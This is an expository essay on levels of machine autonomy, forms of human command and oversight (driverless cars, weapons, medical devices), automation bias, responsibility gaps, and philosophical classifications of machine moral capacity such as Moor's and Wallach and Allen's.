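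Bendel has written that anyone who permits a fully autonomous machine must either restrict it, which he calls a contradiction in terms, or tame it. The contradiction arises only if "fully" means "without any limits". A taxi restricted to one city can still do all of its driving there without a person, and the restriction helps make the claim of full autonomy believable. Bendel's point holds for a machine that can't succeed at a task unless people stop or overrule it along the way, because that machine isn't fully autonomous at the task.

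Driverless cars also have human support. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group affiliated with SAE, published guidance in August 2026 on training the staff who assist Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles from a distance. The guidance calls remote assistance "an important operational function" (AVSC, 2026) and covers the assistants' qualifications, screens and well-being. In remote assistance, unlike remote driving, the car still drives itself. If a lorry is blocking the street, an assistant might confirm that the car may go round it, and the car would then steer and look out for pedestrians. The car is fully autonomous at driving, in SAE's sense, but it might need a person's help to finish some journeys.

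*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, by Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), puts this dependence into a formula:

AutonomyLevel = f(Task, Context, CollaborationPattern)

The last term covers how people and machines coordinate and who makes the decisions. The same program, with the same skills, may have permission to change a prototype by itself but need approval to change software in a heavily regulated industry. The formula includes no method for calculating f, so it serves as a reminder of what people have to specify before they assign a level.

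Hasan and colleagues also compare their five levels with Sheridan and Verplank's ten, but the levels don't match one to one. The comparison lists level 6 of the older scale beside two of the newer levels, one for a program that only carries out assigned tasks and one for a program that can also break its work into parts and start new tasks. The older scale covers who approves an action but not whose idea it was.

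### The case against levels

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that levels of autonomy were not much help in designing systems, and recommended that the Pentagon abandon the debate over how to define them. Its main argument was that a system can be at several levels at once, because some functions may need a person while others run alone, and the mix can change during a mission. A drone might need close supervision over a town and almost none on the flight home. The board wanted designers to record which decisions a person makes and which the computer makes in each phase of a mission, and for each rank involved, from the operator to the commander.

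*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, calls it a myth that autonomy has a single dimension. It separates self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to look after itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. Feng and colleagues draw a similar distinction between an AI agent's capability and its autonomy. The worrying case is a machine that people leave free to do tasks it can't do well.

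Another myth that Bradshaw and colleagues reject is that full autonomy makes collaboration between people and machines unnecessary. Remote assistants for driverless cars are good evidence for their view, since the industry needed new training for people at the levels of automation that were supposed to work without them.

Ranking machines by level of autonomy also implies that human control falls as automation rises. Ben Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist, instead proposes separate scales for automation and human control, so that a design can be high on both. A digital camera, for example, sets its own focus and exposure, but the photographer decides what to photograph and when. Using two scales works well for tools whose user is present and has time to think. It is less convincing for an automatic emergency brake, because no driver could exercise much control in the half-second available.

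Researchers have used levels of automation to predict how operators will perform, for instance when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the engineer David Kaber, agree with him that there is a "frustrating discrepancy" between what such models predict and what happens in real work. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber's article lists further complaints, including that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome.

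A Level 2 car may do more of its owner's driving than a Level 3 car, and the higher number mainly means that the owner may look away. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes Level 3 systems from BMW and Mercedes-Benz that cost €6,000 to €7,000. Until regulators recently allowed higher speeds, they worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways, at up to 60 kilometres an hour. Advanced Level 2 systems, which the industry calls "Level 2+", let people drive hands-free on far more roads as long as they keep watching. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the 7 Series in 2026.

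### Why lawyers and engineers keep the levels

Defenders of levels have their best reply on the question of when a driver may look away from the road. A police officer who finds someone reading at the wheel on a motorway needs to know whether that was allowed. The officer can't decide this from a profile of four functions, but can from a rule that permits reading at Level 3 and forbids it at Level 2. Engineers need definite boundaries as well. If nobody in the car has to take over when a part fails, the car needs another way to steer and brake, and the designers have to know this before they build it.

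SAE issued its levels partly to help regulators, according to Truckinginfo's *SAE International clarifies levels of driving automation in new chart*, and the US Department of Transportation adopted them in its policy on automated vehicles. United Nations rules also treat the levels separately. S&P Global describes one regulation that covers advanced Level 2 systems and keeps the driver responsible, and another that covers Level 3 and makes the manufacturer liable while the system is active. China has approved a safety standard for Levels 3 and 4 that takes effect in July 2027. Motorpage's *Китай вводит единые требования безопасности для беспилотных автомобилей* reports that Level 3 cars will have to be able to hand control back to the driver immediately. Manufacturers will also have to explain a car's level, its limits and the driver's role on their websites and on the car's screen.

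A rule like this can define the driver's duty without ensuring that the driver can perform it. Someone who has been reading for half an hour may need more than a few seconds to understand the traffic. Kaber thinks conditional automation should involve more human interaction than SAE's definition gives it. This is a reasonable worry about Level 3, but a regulator could respond by moving the threshold or banning the level, without abandoning thresholds altogether.

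Thresholds do more damage when people use them as a substitute for judging risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) cites J3016 as an example of how a scale can serve as a basis for regulation, and applies levels made for AI agents in a similar way. It puts any agent whose user can only observe it in the highest risk tier. A program that renames public files overnight would be in the same tier as one that can move a company's money. The highest tier brings the strictest controls, and a company has a limited number of people to check its software, so checking the file-renaming program would leave them less time for riskier ones.

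The reply seems right for boundaries that change what somebody has to do. SAE's boundary between Levels 2 and 3 determines who watches the road, and the one between Levels 3 and 4 determines whether anyone has to be ready to take over. But a passenger has nothing to do at either Level 4 or Level 5, and the boundary between them changes where the car can go.

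## Acting under human command

The military drones that Bendel described in 2013 usually fired on a human command, which in most cases came from the ground station. A human command is a person's order or authorisation on which a machine's action depends. The person might pull the trigger, approve a target that software has proposed, or send the drone to attack any radar it finds in a certain area. In all these cases the drone fires on command, but the person knows much less about the victims in some than in others.

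### Four ways to command a machine

- Steering each movement: a surgeon using a surgical robot sits at a console and moves a pair of controls, and the instruments inside the patient copy the movements on a smaller scale. If the surgeon's hands stop, so do the instruments.
- Approving each act: the semi-automatic defibrillator on the wall of a railway station analyses the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed. If a shock might help, it charges itself and tells the bystander to press a button. It gives no shock until somebody does.
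- Authorising a class of acts in advance: an implanted defibrillator gives its shocks without asking. A cardiologist has set the heart rhythms that should trigger one, perhaps years earlier, and the patient may be unconscious when it happens.
- Supervising with the power to stop: driverless metro trains run all day without anyone approving their departures. Staff in a control room watch them and can halt them.

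Several of these can apply to one machine at once. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a crew of three to six people behind a typical small attack drone on either side in Ukraine. A pilot steers the drone, and a commander decides whether it may strike. Bendel's remark still describes that arrangement well.

A person can also approve an act without judging whether it is right. Most bystanders can't read a heart rhythm, so they have no view on whether the patient needs a shock. They can see whether someone is still touching the patient, which is a good reason to leave the button to them, but it would be odd to say they made the medical decision.

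When a human authorises a class of actions in advance, much depends on how wide the class is and how long the order stands. The cardiologist's order covers one patient and a narrow range of rhythms. An order to attack any radar in a region for the next six hours covers radars nobody has seen yet, including one the enemy moves next to a school in the fifth hour.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary comes from debates about weapons. In *Losing Humanity*, its 2012 report against "killer robots", Human Rights Watch distinguished three kinds of weapon by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both by itself while an operator oversees it and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it does both without any human input or interaction.

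Human Rights Watch added that a weapon with a human on the loop could count as fully autonomous if the supervision was very limited. This is sensible, because the power to stop a machine is useful only if there is time to use it. Suppose a ship's gun fires four seconds after it selects a target, and the officer watching it needs ten seconds to recognise a friendly aircraft and press the stop button. The officer is out of the loop for that shot, despite being assigned to supervise the gun.

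The three terms describe people's role while the machine is running and leave out what people did beforehand. Nobody is in or on the loop when an implanted defibrillator delivers a shock, yet the device is under tighter human command than many machines that somebody is watching. The terms also apply to particular acts, so a drone's pilot may be in the loop for firing a weapon and out of it for the small corrections that keep the drone level.

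### The Pentagon's definitions

The United States has official definitions of its own in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023):

- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
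- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement before unacceptable levels of damage occur.

These correspond roughly to a human in, out of and on the loop, except that the directive counts supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon. The directive also allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones and time the shot, provided that the operator still decides which targets to engage.

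The directive's phrase "specific target group" decides some of the harder cases. It covers a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank. A missile therefore counts as semi-autonomous when an officer sends it against the column on the north road, but as autonomous when an officer sends it to find and destroy any tank of a certain model. Both officers have authorised a class of acts in advance, but the second has described the targets without picking them out. The directive seems right to draw the line there, since the second officer can't know how many tanks there are or what is parked beside them.

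Homing missiles that lock on after launch show a weakness in the directive's categories. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. But the seeker can't tell a chosen tank from another one, and a missile classed as semi-autonomous could still hit a bus that drives into view at the wrong moment. The same missile could fall into either category depending on how people intend to use it, so inspecting it won't reveal the category.

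The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that they approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 edition, noted that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appeared in the department's policy. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Exemptions include supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks, as long as they select only equipment, such as incoming missiles, as targets.

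Both the definitions and the practice may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days, but the deadline apparently passed without a new edition. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from the same month, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April. In it, the Pentagon envisions a move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to ones in which AI initiates them and people monitor. People would then supervise actions instead of approving them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine concerns the future.

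*Defining Autonomy* calls for the updated directive to cover software that selects targets and commands other weapons, as well as the drones and missiles that carry out the attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues instead for tightening the existing terms, which it says people routinely confuse. The case for including the software is strong if it can order a strike by itself. It is less clear how to treat software that picks a target and waits for an officer to click "approve". Formally, the officer has selected the target, but whether the officer really made that choice depends on what they knew and had time to consider.

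### Meaningful human control

According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023), automated warfare commonly requires only that someone be "in the kill chain", although that person may have little time, incomplete information and a tendency to accept the machine's suggestions. Opponents of autonomous weapons wanted a stricter test. Campaigners and diplomats began to ask for "meaningful human control", without agreeing on what made control meaningful.

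Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave the phrase a philosophical definition based on a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. It holds that people are responsible for an action if it came from their own decision-making mechanism and that mechanism responds to reasons. A shoplifter who would have put a bottle back if they had seen a guard has such a mechanism. Someone acting under hypnosis may not, because no reason would have made a difference. Fischer and Ravizza mostly had in mind mechanisms inside one person's head, but the paper extends the idea to machines through which people act, so that a drone can be part of the mechanism behind a commander's action.

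The account has two conditions. The tracking condition is that the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. The tracing condition is that the outcome must always be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. This person must be able to understand both what the system can do and that others may justifiably blame them for its effects.

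We can test for tracking by changing a reason and asking whether the machine's behaviour would change with it. Suppose a commander sends a drone against a group of armed men, and one of them drops his rifle and raises his hands. The commander now has a moral reason to spare him. The drone tracks that reason only if it would hold its fire. Tracking doesn't require anyone to press a button. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) contrasts tracking with classic engineering theories of control, which emphasise the causal connection between controller and machine.

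An ordinary landmine can meet the tracing condition while failing the tracking condition. The soldier who buries it knows what it does and can expect blame if a child steps on it. But the mine explodes whether a child or a soldier steps on it, so it doesn't respond to the relevant reasons.

In the opposite, less familiar case, a machine tracks the right reasons but doesn't meet the tracing condition, because nobody is in a position to answer for it. An example would be a sentry gun that reliably spares anyone who surrenders, perhaps more reliably than a frightened young soldier would. Its designers don't know where it is in use, the army bought it through a dealer, and the officer who switches it on knows only that it is "safe". Nobody understands how it recognises surrender or when it might fail.

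On this account, being in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. The implanted defibrillator is plausibly under such control even though nobody approves its shocks. An officer who approves a target every few seconds may be in the loop without having meaningful control. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) similarly argues that involving a person guarantees little if the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

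It is difficult to say whose reasons a machine should track, and which ones. A drone that kills prisoners on command tracks its commander's intentions perfectly. But if only moral reasons count, as in the 2018 definition, the drone fails the tracking condition, which implies that the commander lacked meaningful control over it. That would be a strange conclusion to reach in a war crimes trial. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* also counts the controller's intentions and goals, which avoids this conclusion but makes "meaningful" control compatible with atrocity. It is probably best to treat the account as a standard for designing machines. A guilty person can have full control, in the ordinary sense, over a machine that doesn't meet that standard.

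### Does the person really decide?

A person can have authority over a machine and still decide very little. In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on two causes of this, complacency and automation bias. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than it needs, and it appears mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention. Automation bias means relying on a computer's advice instead of looking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the computer didn't report it, and errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey found both in experts as well as novices. Practice didn't cure complacency, and training and instructions didn't prevent automation bias.

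Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured this effect in a well-known experiment published in 1999. Students did simulated flying tasks using accurate instruments that showed all the information they needed. Some also had a computer aid that was usually but not always right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded only 59 per cent of the time, while students without an aid responded to 97 per cent of these events. The experiment tested students at a screen rather than pilots in real danger.

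Doctors make similar mistakes with language models. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose, with optional advice from ChatGPT. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the group with unaltered advice. The results show that trained professionals who make the final decision often fail to catch bad advice. The trial was small and had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether doctors would do better by ignoring the advice altogether.

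Another 2025 experiment did compare people with and without help. Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Their accuracy improved overall, but in 7 per cent of cases the experts abandoned a correct answer because the AI's was wrong. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, although it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Automation bias alone doesn't show that people should work without machines. It matters most when people trust a system because a human checks it, as is often the case with weapons.

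The closest evidence for weapons comes from a 2024 survey experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little more tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers respond as the public did, a short introductory course could make an operator worse at catching the machine's errors.

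#### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air defence system that can fire with or without a person's approval of each shot. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile. The jet's identification signal wasn't working, and the battery had poor communications with other units. British investigators found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad.

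On 2 April another battery killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, after Patriot computers reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* that an officer told the battery to bring its launchers to "ready", and the system, which was in its automatic firing mode, launched without anyone ordering the shot.

The Defense Science Board concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. The two deadly errors still differed. The crew that shot down the Tornado had to decide whether to fire, and relied on the machine's evidence. In the F/A-18 case, the officer seems to have thought that firing would take a further order, but the order to "bring your launchers to ready" in effect authorised any shot the computer selected. Soldiers under attack can lose track of which form of command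 they are using, and the only difference between the two may be a setting on a console.

Supervision works only if somebody is watching. In the fatal Uber test-car crash of 2018, the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Users of AI agents tire of approving one request after another. Sometimes organisations haven't planned for anyone to watch. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It covered ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and officials on three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, so this might still change.

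Nominal command can also put the blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the manufacturer and the institution. Keeping someone in the loop to have somebody to blame is unfair to that person and doesn't make the machine safer.

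### The responsibility gap

If the operator isn't really to blame, it may be that nobody is. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn would produce harms of this kind, and called the problem a responsibility gap. One of his examples is an elevator system that learns from experience how to serve a building, and one day leaves an executive stranded on an upper floor until an important meeting is over. The argument goes roughly like this:

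1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can act on them.
2. A machine that keeps learning in use follows rules that nobody wrote and that may change after it leaves the factory. Neither its makers nor its users can predict everything it will do.
3. Without that ability to predict, neither makers nor users have enough control over some of what it does.
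4. The machine can't be responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. The worry is that when a machine kills someone, in a sense on purpose, people will look for someone to blame and find nobody who meets the conditions. This responsibility gap differs from an accident such as a fatal lightning strike, where nobody is responsible and nobody seems to deserve blame.

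The first and fourth premises are fairly safe for today's machines, and the second is true of many of them. The third is weak because people can control a risk without predicting the particular event. A dog's owner can't predict when it will bite but can keep it on a lead, and we blame owners who don't. Someone who releases a machine knowing its behaviour is unpredictable has at least decided to take that risk with other people's safety.

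Johannes Himmelreich replied in 2019 that military commanders have some control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts unjustified harm, contrary to a premise of the argument for a gap. A commander decides whether to deploy the weapon at all, and the harm depends on that decision even if the weapon selects the target. Himmelreich thinks that people in command can be responsible because of their position, as they can be for what their subordinates do. He seems right about control, but the first premise also concerns knowledge. A commander may have had excellent test results and no reason to expect the failure, and so might not deserve blame for a death they had the power to prevent.

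Sven Nyholm argues in a 2018 paper that self-driving cars and military robots are agents of a limited sort, which act in collaboration with people rather than alone. These people have set the machines' goals, supervise them and can stop or change them. To find out who is responsible, we should ask who those people are. It will often be the owner if the owner has to watch the road, but the manufacturer is the better candidate if it monitors and updates the car while the passenger reads. This approach is more useful than saying that "humans" are responsible, because the answer changes with the form of command. It works less well where command is divided among many people, since each of the six people behind a drone strike, and each of the hundreds who wrote and tested the drone's software, might have done a small part of the job reasonably well.

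These replies narrow the gap but don't quite close it. In most of the remaining cases, everybody took proper care and a machine did something terrible anyway. Some of these are accidents, and a court could still make the manufacturer pay compensation, since strict liability doesn't depend on blame. Another option, based on the tracing condition, is to refuse to deploy a machine unless somebody understands it well enough to answer for it. That would prevent many gaps, but it would also mean giving up some machines that might have saved lives.

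John Danaher argued in 2022 that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some decisions are tragic, meaning every option wrongs somebody or leaves a serious moral loss. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients can have excellent reasons for the choice and still be troubled by it for years. Danaher thinks people handle such choices badly, either by pretending there was a right answer or by placing all the responsibility on one person. Delegating the choice to a machine could relieve the people involved of some of that burden, which may make any resulting responsibility gap worth having.

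Danaher doesn't claim that every responsibility gap is good, and the argument is convincing only for a narrow set of cases. The hospital would still have to decide how the machine ranks patients, so part of the tragic choice would move from the ward to a committee, where it might be easier to bear because the patients aren't yet known. People may also delegate for bad reasons. An army that wants nobody held responsible for civilian deaths could call a careless strike a tragic choice. Danaher's argument doesn't excuse that army, because the choice was tragic only if every alternative, including not firing, would also have involved a serious wrong.

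## Moral capacity as a separate scale

Suppose two hospitals use software in deciding who gets a ventilator. In the first, a program assigns ventilators without human approval, strictly in the order in which patients arrived. In the second, a program compares patients' needs and chances of recovery and flags choices that might be unfair, but a doctor makes every decision. The first program is more independent, but the second is much better at identifying what matters morally. A scale of autonomy measures only independence, so philosophers have proposed separate scales for moral capacity.

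### Moor's four kinds

The best-known classification comes from the American philosopher James Moor, who published it in 2006. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, explains the four kinds with these examples:

- An ethical-impact agent has good or bad effects, whether or not anyone intended them. A computerised watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
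- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cockpit warning alerts pilots when the ground is near or another plane is on a collision course. A cash machine has to pay out the right amount, and it checks that the money is available.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor had only fictional examples, such as Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act.
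- A full ethical agent can also make such judgements, but has consciousness, free will and intentionality (its thoughts are about things) as well. Moor's example is a normal adult human.

Moor describes explicit agents as acting "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". A cash machine acts according to honesty, but its program contains no concept of honesty.

The scheme also covers unethical machines. A computer infected with a virus that makes it send spam, for example, is an implicit unethical agent, with a built-in vice.

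A machine can be more than one kind of agent. A cash machine is an implicit agent because its daily withdrawal limit protects people whose cards get stolen. In a casino, it is also an ethical-impact agent in a way its designers may never have considered.

Moor adds that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) describes two medical machines that show how. One estimates patients' blood sugar from video and offers them insulin when the estimate reaches a set level. The difficult part of its job is factual, and the moral part is a single clear rule. The other learns from examples when the duty to protect a patient's health outweighs the duty to respect the patient's wishes, which is a hard moral problem. Many machines would fall between these two.

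Cave and colleagues also separate the capacity for ethical reasoning from ethical alignment, meaning behaviour that is at least ethically acceptable. A cash machine that dispenses the right amount is aligned without reasoning about ethics. A machine could also reason about ethics and still behave badly, so a higher place on Moor's scale does not guarantee better behaviour.

To find out how competent an explicit agent is, Moor would compare its decisions with people's judgements about what a robot should do, or ask it to justify its decisions. He prefers the second method because people often disagree about the right decision. Even if a machine is competent, it might be wrong to use it. A robot could be good at choosing someone's next meal, but she would probably still want to choose it herself.

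Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, object that Moor's distinction depends on how a machine reasons internally, which is very hard to find out for complex software. They want a test that an outside observer can apply. A machine meets an expectation implicitly if it lacks the ability to violate it. It is an explicit agent in a given situation if it meets two conditions:

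1. Some theory of which actions are ethical partly predicts what the machine does, and predicts it better than any other known theory.
2. Nobody can guarantee that the machine will always choose one of those ethical actions.

One example is a robotic floor cleaner in a house with a toddler and a staircase. The cleaner is an explicit agent if the best theory of its behaviour is that it avoids pushing toddlers down the stairs, but the manufacturer can't rule out that it will push one. Legally, an implicit agent that breaks a rule it was supposed to be unable to break is a defective product, but when an explicit agent does something terrible, people also have to ask whether it had a good reason.

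Oddly, the second condition implies that the cleaner would stop being an explicit agent if engineers improved it until they could prove that it would never push anyone, even though it might reason exactly as before.

### Wallach and Allen's two axes

Moor's kinds form a single scale, but Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's 2009 book *Moral Machines* uses separate scales for autonomy and ethical sensitivity. Yale Scientific, a student magazine, explains autonomy as what a technology has the power to do and ethical sensitivity as the inputs it can use to make decisions. Its example of a thermostat, which is sensitive to temperature, is confusing because temperature usually isn't a moral matter. Ethical sensitivity is sensitivity to morally relevant facts, such as whether someone is in pain or has refused treatment.

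Wallach and Allen distinguish three stages along these axes. In operational morality, designers and users have settled everything of moral importance beforehand. In functional morality, the machine itself can assess and respond to moral challenges. Full moral agency is the stage that people have reached. Misselhorn places four things on the axes roughly like this:

| Thing | Autonomy | Ethical sensitivity | Stage |
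|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | None | None | None |
| Child safety lock | None | Some, all of it from the designer | Operational morality |
| Autopilot | High | Little or none | Functional morality |
| MedEthEx, a program that gives advice on medical ethics | Little or none | High | Functional morality |

The lock's sensitivity is crude because it keeps children out by requiring strength or skill, which may also keep out an adult with arthritis. The autopilot seems to be placed at too high a stage, since an autopilot that holds a course and an altitude doesn't assess any moral challenge. MedEthEx fits functional morality better, because it can advise a doctor on how to weigh a patient's privacy against the duty of care.

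The axes are independent because engineers can move a machine along one without moving it along the other. If an airline lets an autopilot fly for six hours instead of two, the autopilot becomes more autonomous but no better at recognising a moral problem. If a hospital connected MedEthEx to a device that carried out its advice, MedEthEx would become much more autonomous, but its sensitivity would stay the same. Engineers could also raise its sensitivity by adding duties for it to consider, and still leave every decision to the doctor.

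### The argument for "ethical subroutines"

That the axes are independent doesn't mean that every combination is safe. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, argue that machines need more moral capacity as they become more autonomous. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Hundreds of engineers, often at different companies, build the parts of a complex system. Perhaps none of them fully understands how the system will respond to something new.
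2. They therefore can't decide in advance what it should do in every situation.
3. If the system works alone in such situations, it can avoid harming people only by recognising possible harm and choosing its actions accordingly.
4. So the more a system works by itself in varied surroundings, the more it needs "ethical subroutines".

Allen had experienced a mild version of the problem. He drove from Texas to California and did not use one of his credit cards until he bought fuel near the Pacific coast. The card company's computer flagged the account because the purchase was almost 2,000 miles from his home and there had been none on the way. He could not use the card until he telephoned and a person removed the flag. The computer could detect an unusual purchase, but presumably could not tell that a driver was stranded. Allen and colleagues ask how people would feel if an automated medical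 system refused someone a life-saving operation.

The story also suggests human intervention as a solution, since a person on the telephone had to put things right. Allen and colleagues accept that people should intervene more if engineers can't build enough moral capacity. Their argument therefore shows that high autonomy with low sensitivity is dangerous in an unpredictable setting. Engineers can respond by raising the machine's sensitivity, lowering its autonomy or choosing a more predictable setting.

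### Safe machines or moral machines

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think machines need to be safe but don't need to reason morally. Lift doors have sensors that stop them closing on people, lawnmowers have guards over the blades, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. Care home staff expect a therapy dog to be reliable and gentle, but don't expect it to reason about ethics. Calling a machine "moral" may also lead people to believe that it cares about them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also worry that people who leave moral decisions to machines could become worse at making their own.

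Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that safety isn't enough in some cases:

- Harm may come from inaction. A safe robot won't knock you into a river, but it won't try to pull you out either.
- One person's safety may conflict with another's, as when a robotic triage nurse has too little medicine for everyone.
- Safety may conflict with another value. A robot designed only for safety might keep pressing a patient to take medicine that the patient has chosen to refuse.

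Formosa and Ryan's case for giving machines moral capacity is strongest when asking a person would take too long, as in a car that is about to crash. They don't conclude that every machine needs it. A toaster doesn't, and even when a machine's task involves a moral decision, a person may be able to make that decision instead.

One of van Wynsberghe and Robbins's own examples seems to support their opponents. A woman who has been drinking at home tries to drive away from a violent partner, but the breathalyser in her car won't let it start. They use the case to show how hard it is to say what counts as misuse. But a breathalyser lock is the kind of safety device they recommend, and it fails her because it responds only to alcohol. A machine sensitive to more of the situation might let her drive. It might also let a drunk driver who lied convincingly do the same, so the example doesn't prove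 that such a machine would be better overall.

The dispute is partly about where to draw the line. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* treats sensitivity to moral implications as an extension of engineers' ordinary concern with safety. Formosa and Ryan imagine a car that, when it can't avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and steers towards the smaller group. They classify it as a very simple explicit agent. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues would probably call it implicit, because they hold that a machine isn't reasoning about ethics for itself if it only maximises a quantity that people have specified. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could then accept the car as a machine with an unusual safety feature, although whoever chose that feature would still have made a moral decision.

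The patient who refuses medicine is a harder case. How long the robot should wait and how firmly it should remind the patient depend on the patient's illness and reasons for refusing, so no manufacturer can settle this for everyone in advance. Formosa and Ryan are right that such a robot needs some moral capacity if it has to work alone. But a robot that reasons badly about refusals could do more harm than one that records them and calls a nurse, so the second robot is probably the better choice if a nurse is available.

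### Are the lesser kinds agents at all?

Formosa and Ryan admit that "agent" makes little sense for a kettle that can burn your hand, which would be an ethical-impact agent on Moor's scale. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, goes further and argues that only full ethical agents are agents at all. Wandmacher allows that there could be moral machines one day, but they would have to be full moral agents, not machines that merely model moral behaviour.

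Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), reaches a similar conclusion from the standard philosophical account of action, which has five conditions: the agent has mental states, including an intending to act; an outward event occurs; the mental states cause that event; the event has an effect; and the effect is on someone or something that it can help or harm. A computer that turns off a patient's life support plausibly meets the last four, but Johnson argues that it fails the first, because an intending to act arises from freedom, which computers don't have. She still thinks computers belong within morality, since people make them for a purpose, and that when someone acts with a computer, we should evaluate the designer, the user and the computer together.

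Sullins (2006) argues in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person. For Sullins, the robot must be significantly independent of its programmers and operators. It must be impossible to explain its behaviour without ascribing to it an intention to do good or harm, and it must behave in a way that shows an understanding of its responsibility to others.

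Moor defends his view by comparing ethics with chess. A chess program has neither consciousness nor free will, but it can play chess because it gets the relevant information and processes it well. He thinks a machine could do ethics in the same way. The comparison works for reaching good decisions but less well for acting from ethics, because a chess move is equally good whatever the player's reasons, while many people think a kind act is worth less if it is done for the wrong reasons.

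The word "agent" matters little for classification. Cave and colleagues avoid it because it suggests that machines have rights and responsibilities, and they refer instead to machines with a capacity for ethical reasoning. The same differences still separate the cash machine from MedEthEx under this wording, but Moor's fourth kind looks out of place. His first three kinds differ in how a machine handles moral matters, while the fourth adds consciousness and free will, and a conscious being could still be very bad at ethical reasoning.

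### Where language models fall

In 2007 Moor considered explicit ethical agents futuristic. Language models now do much of what he described. When given an unfamiliar dilemma, they name the competing considerations, recommend a course of action and defend it. Formosa and Ryan, writing before ChatGPT, already counted a neural network trained on ethical data as a potential explicit agent if it could adjust its behaviour to new situations.

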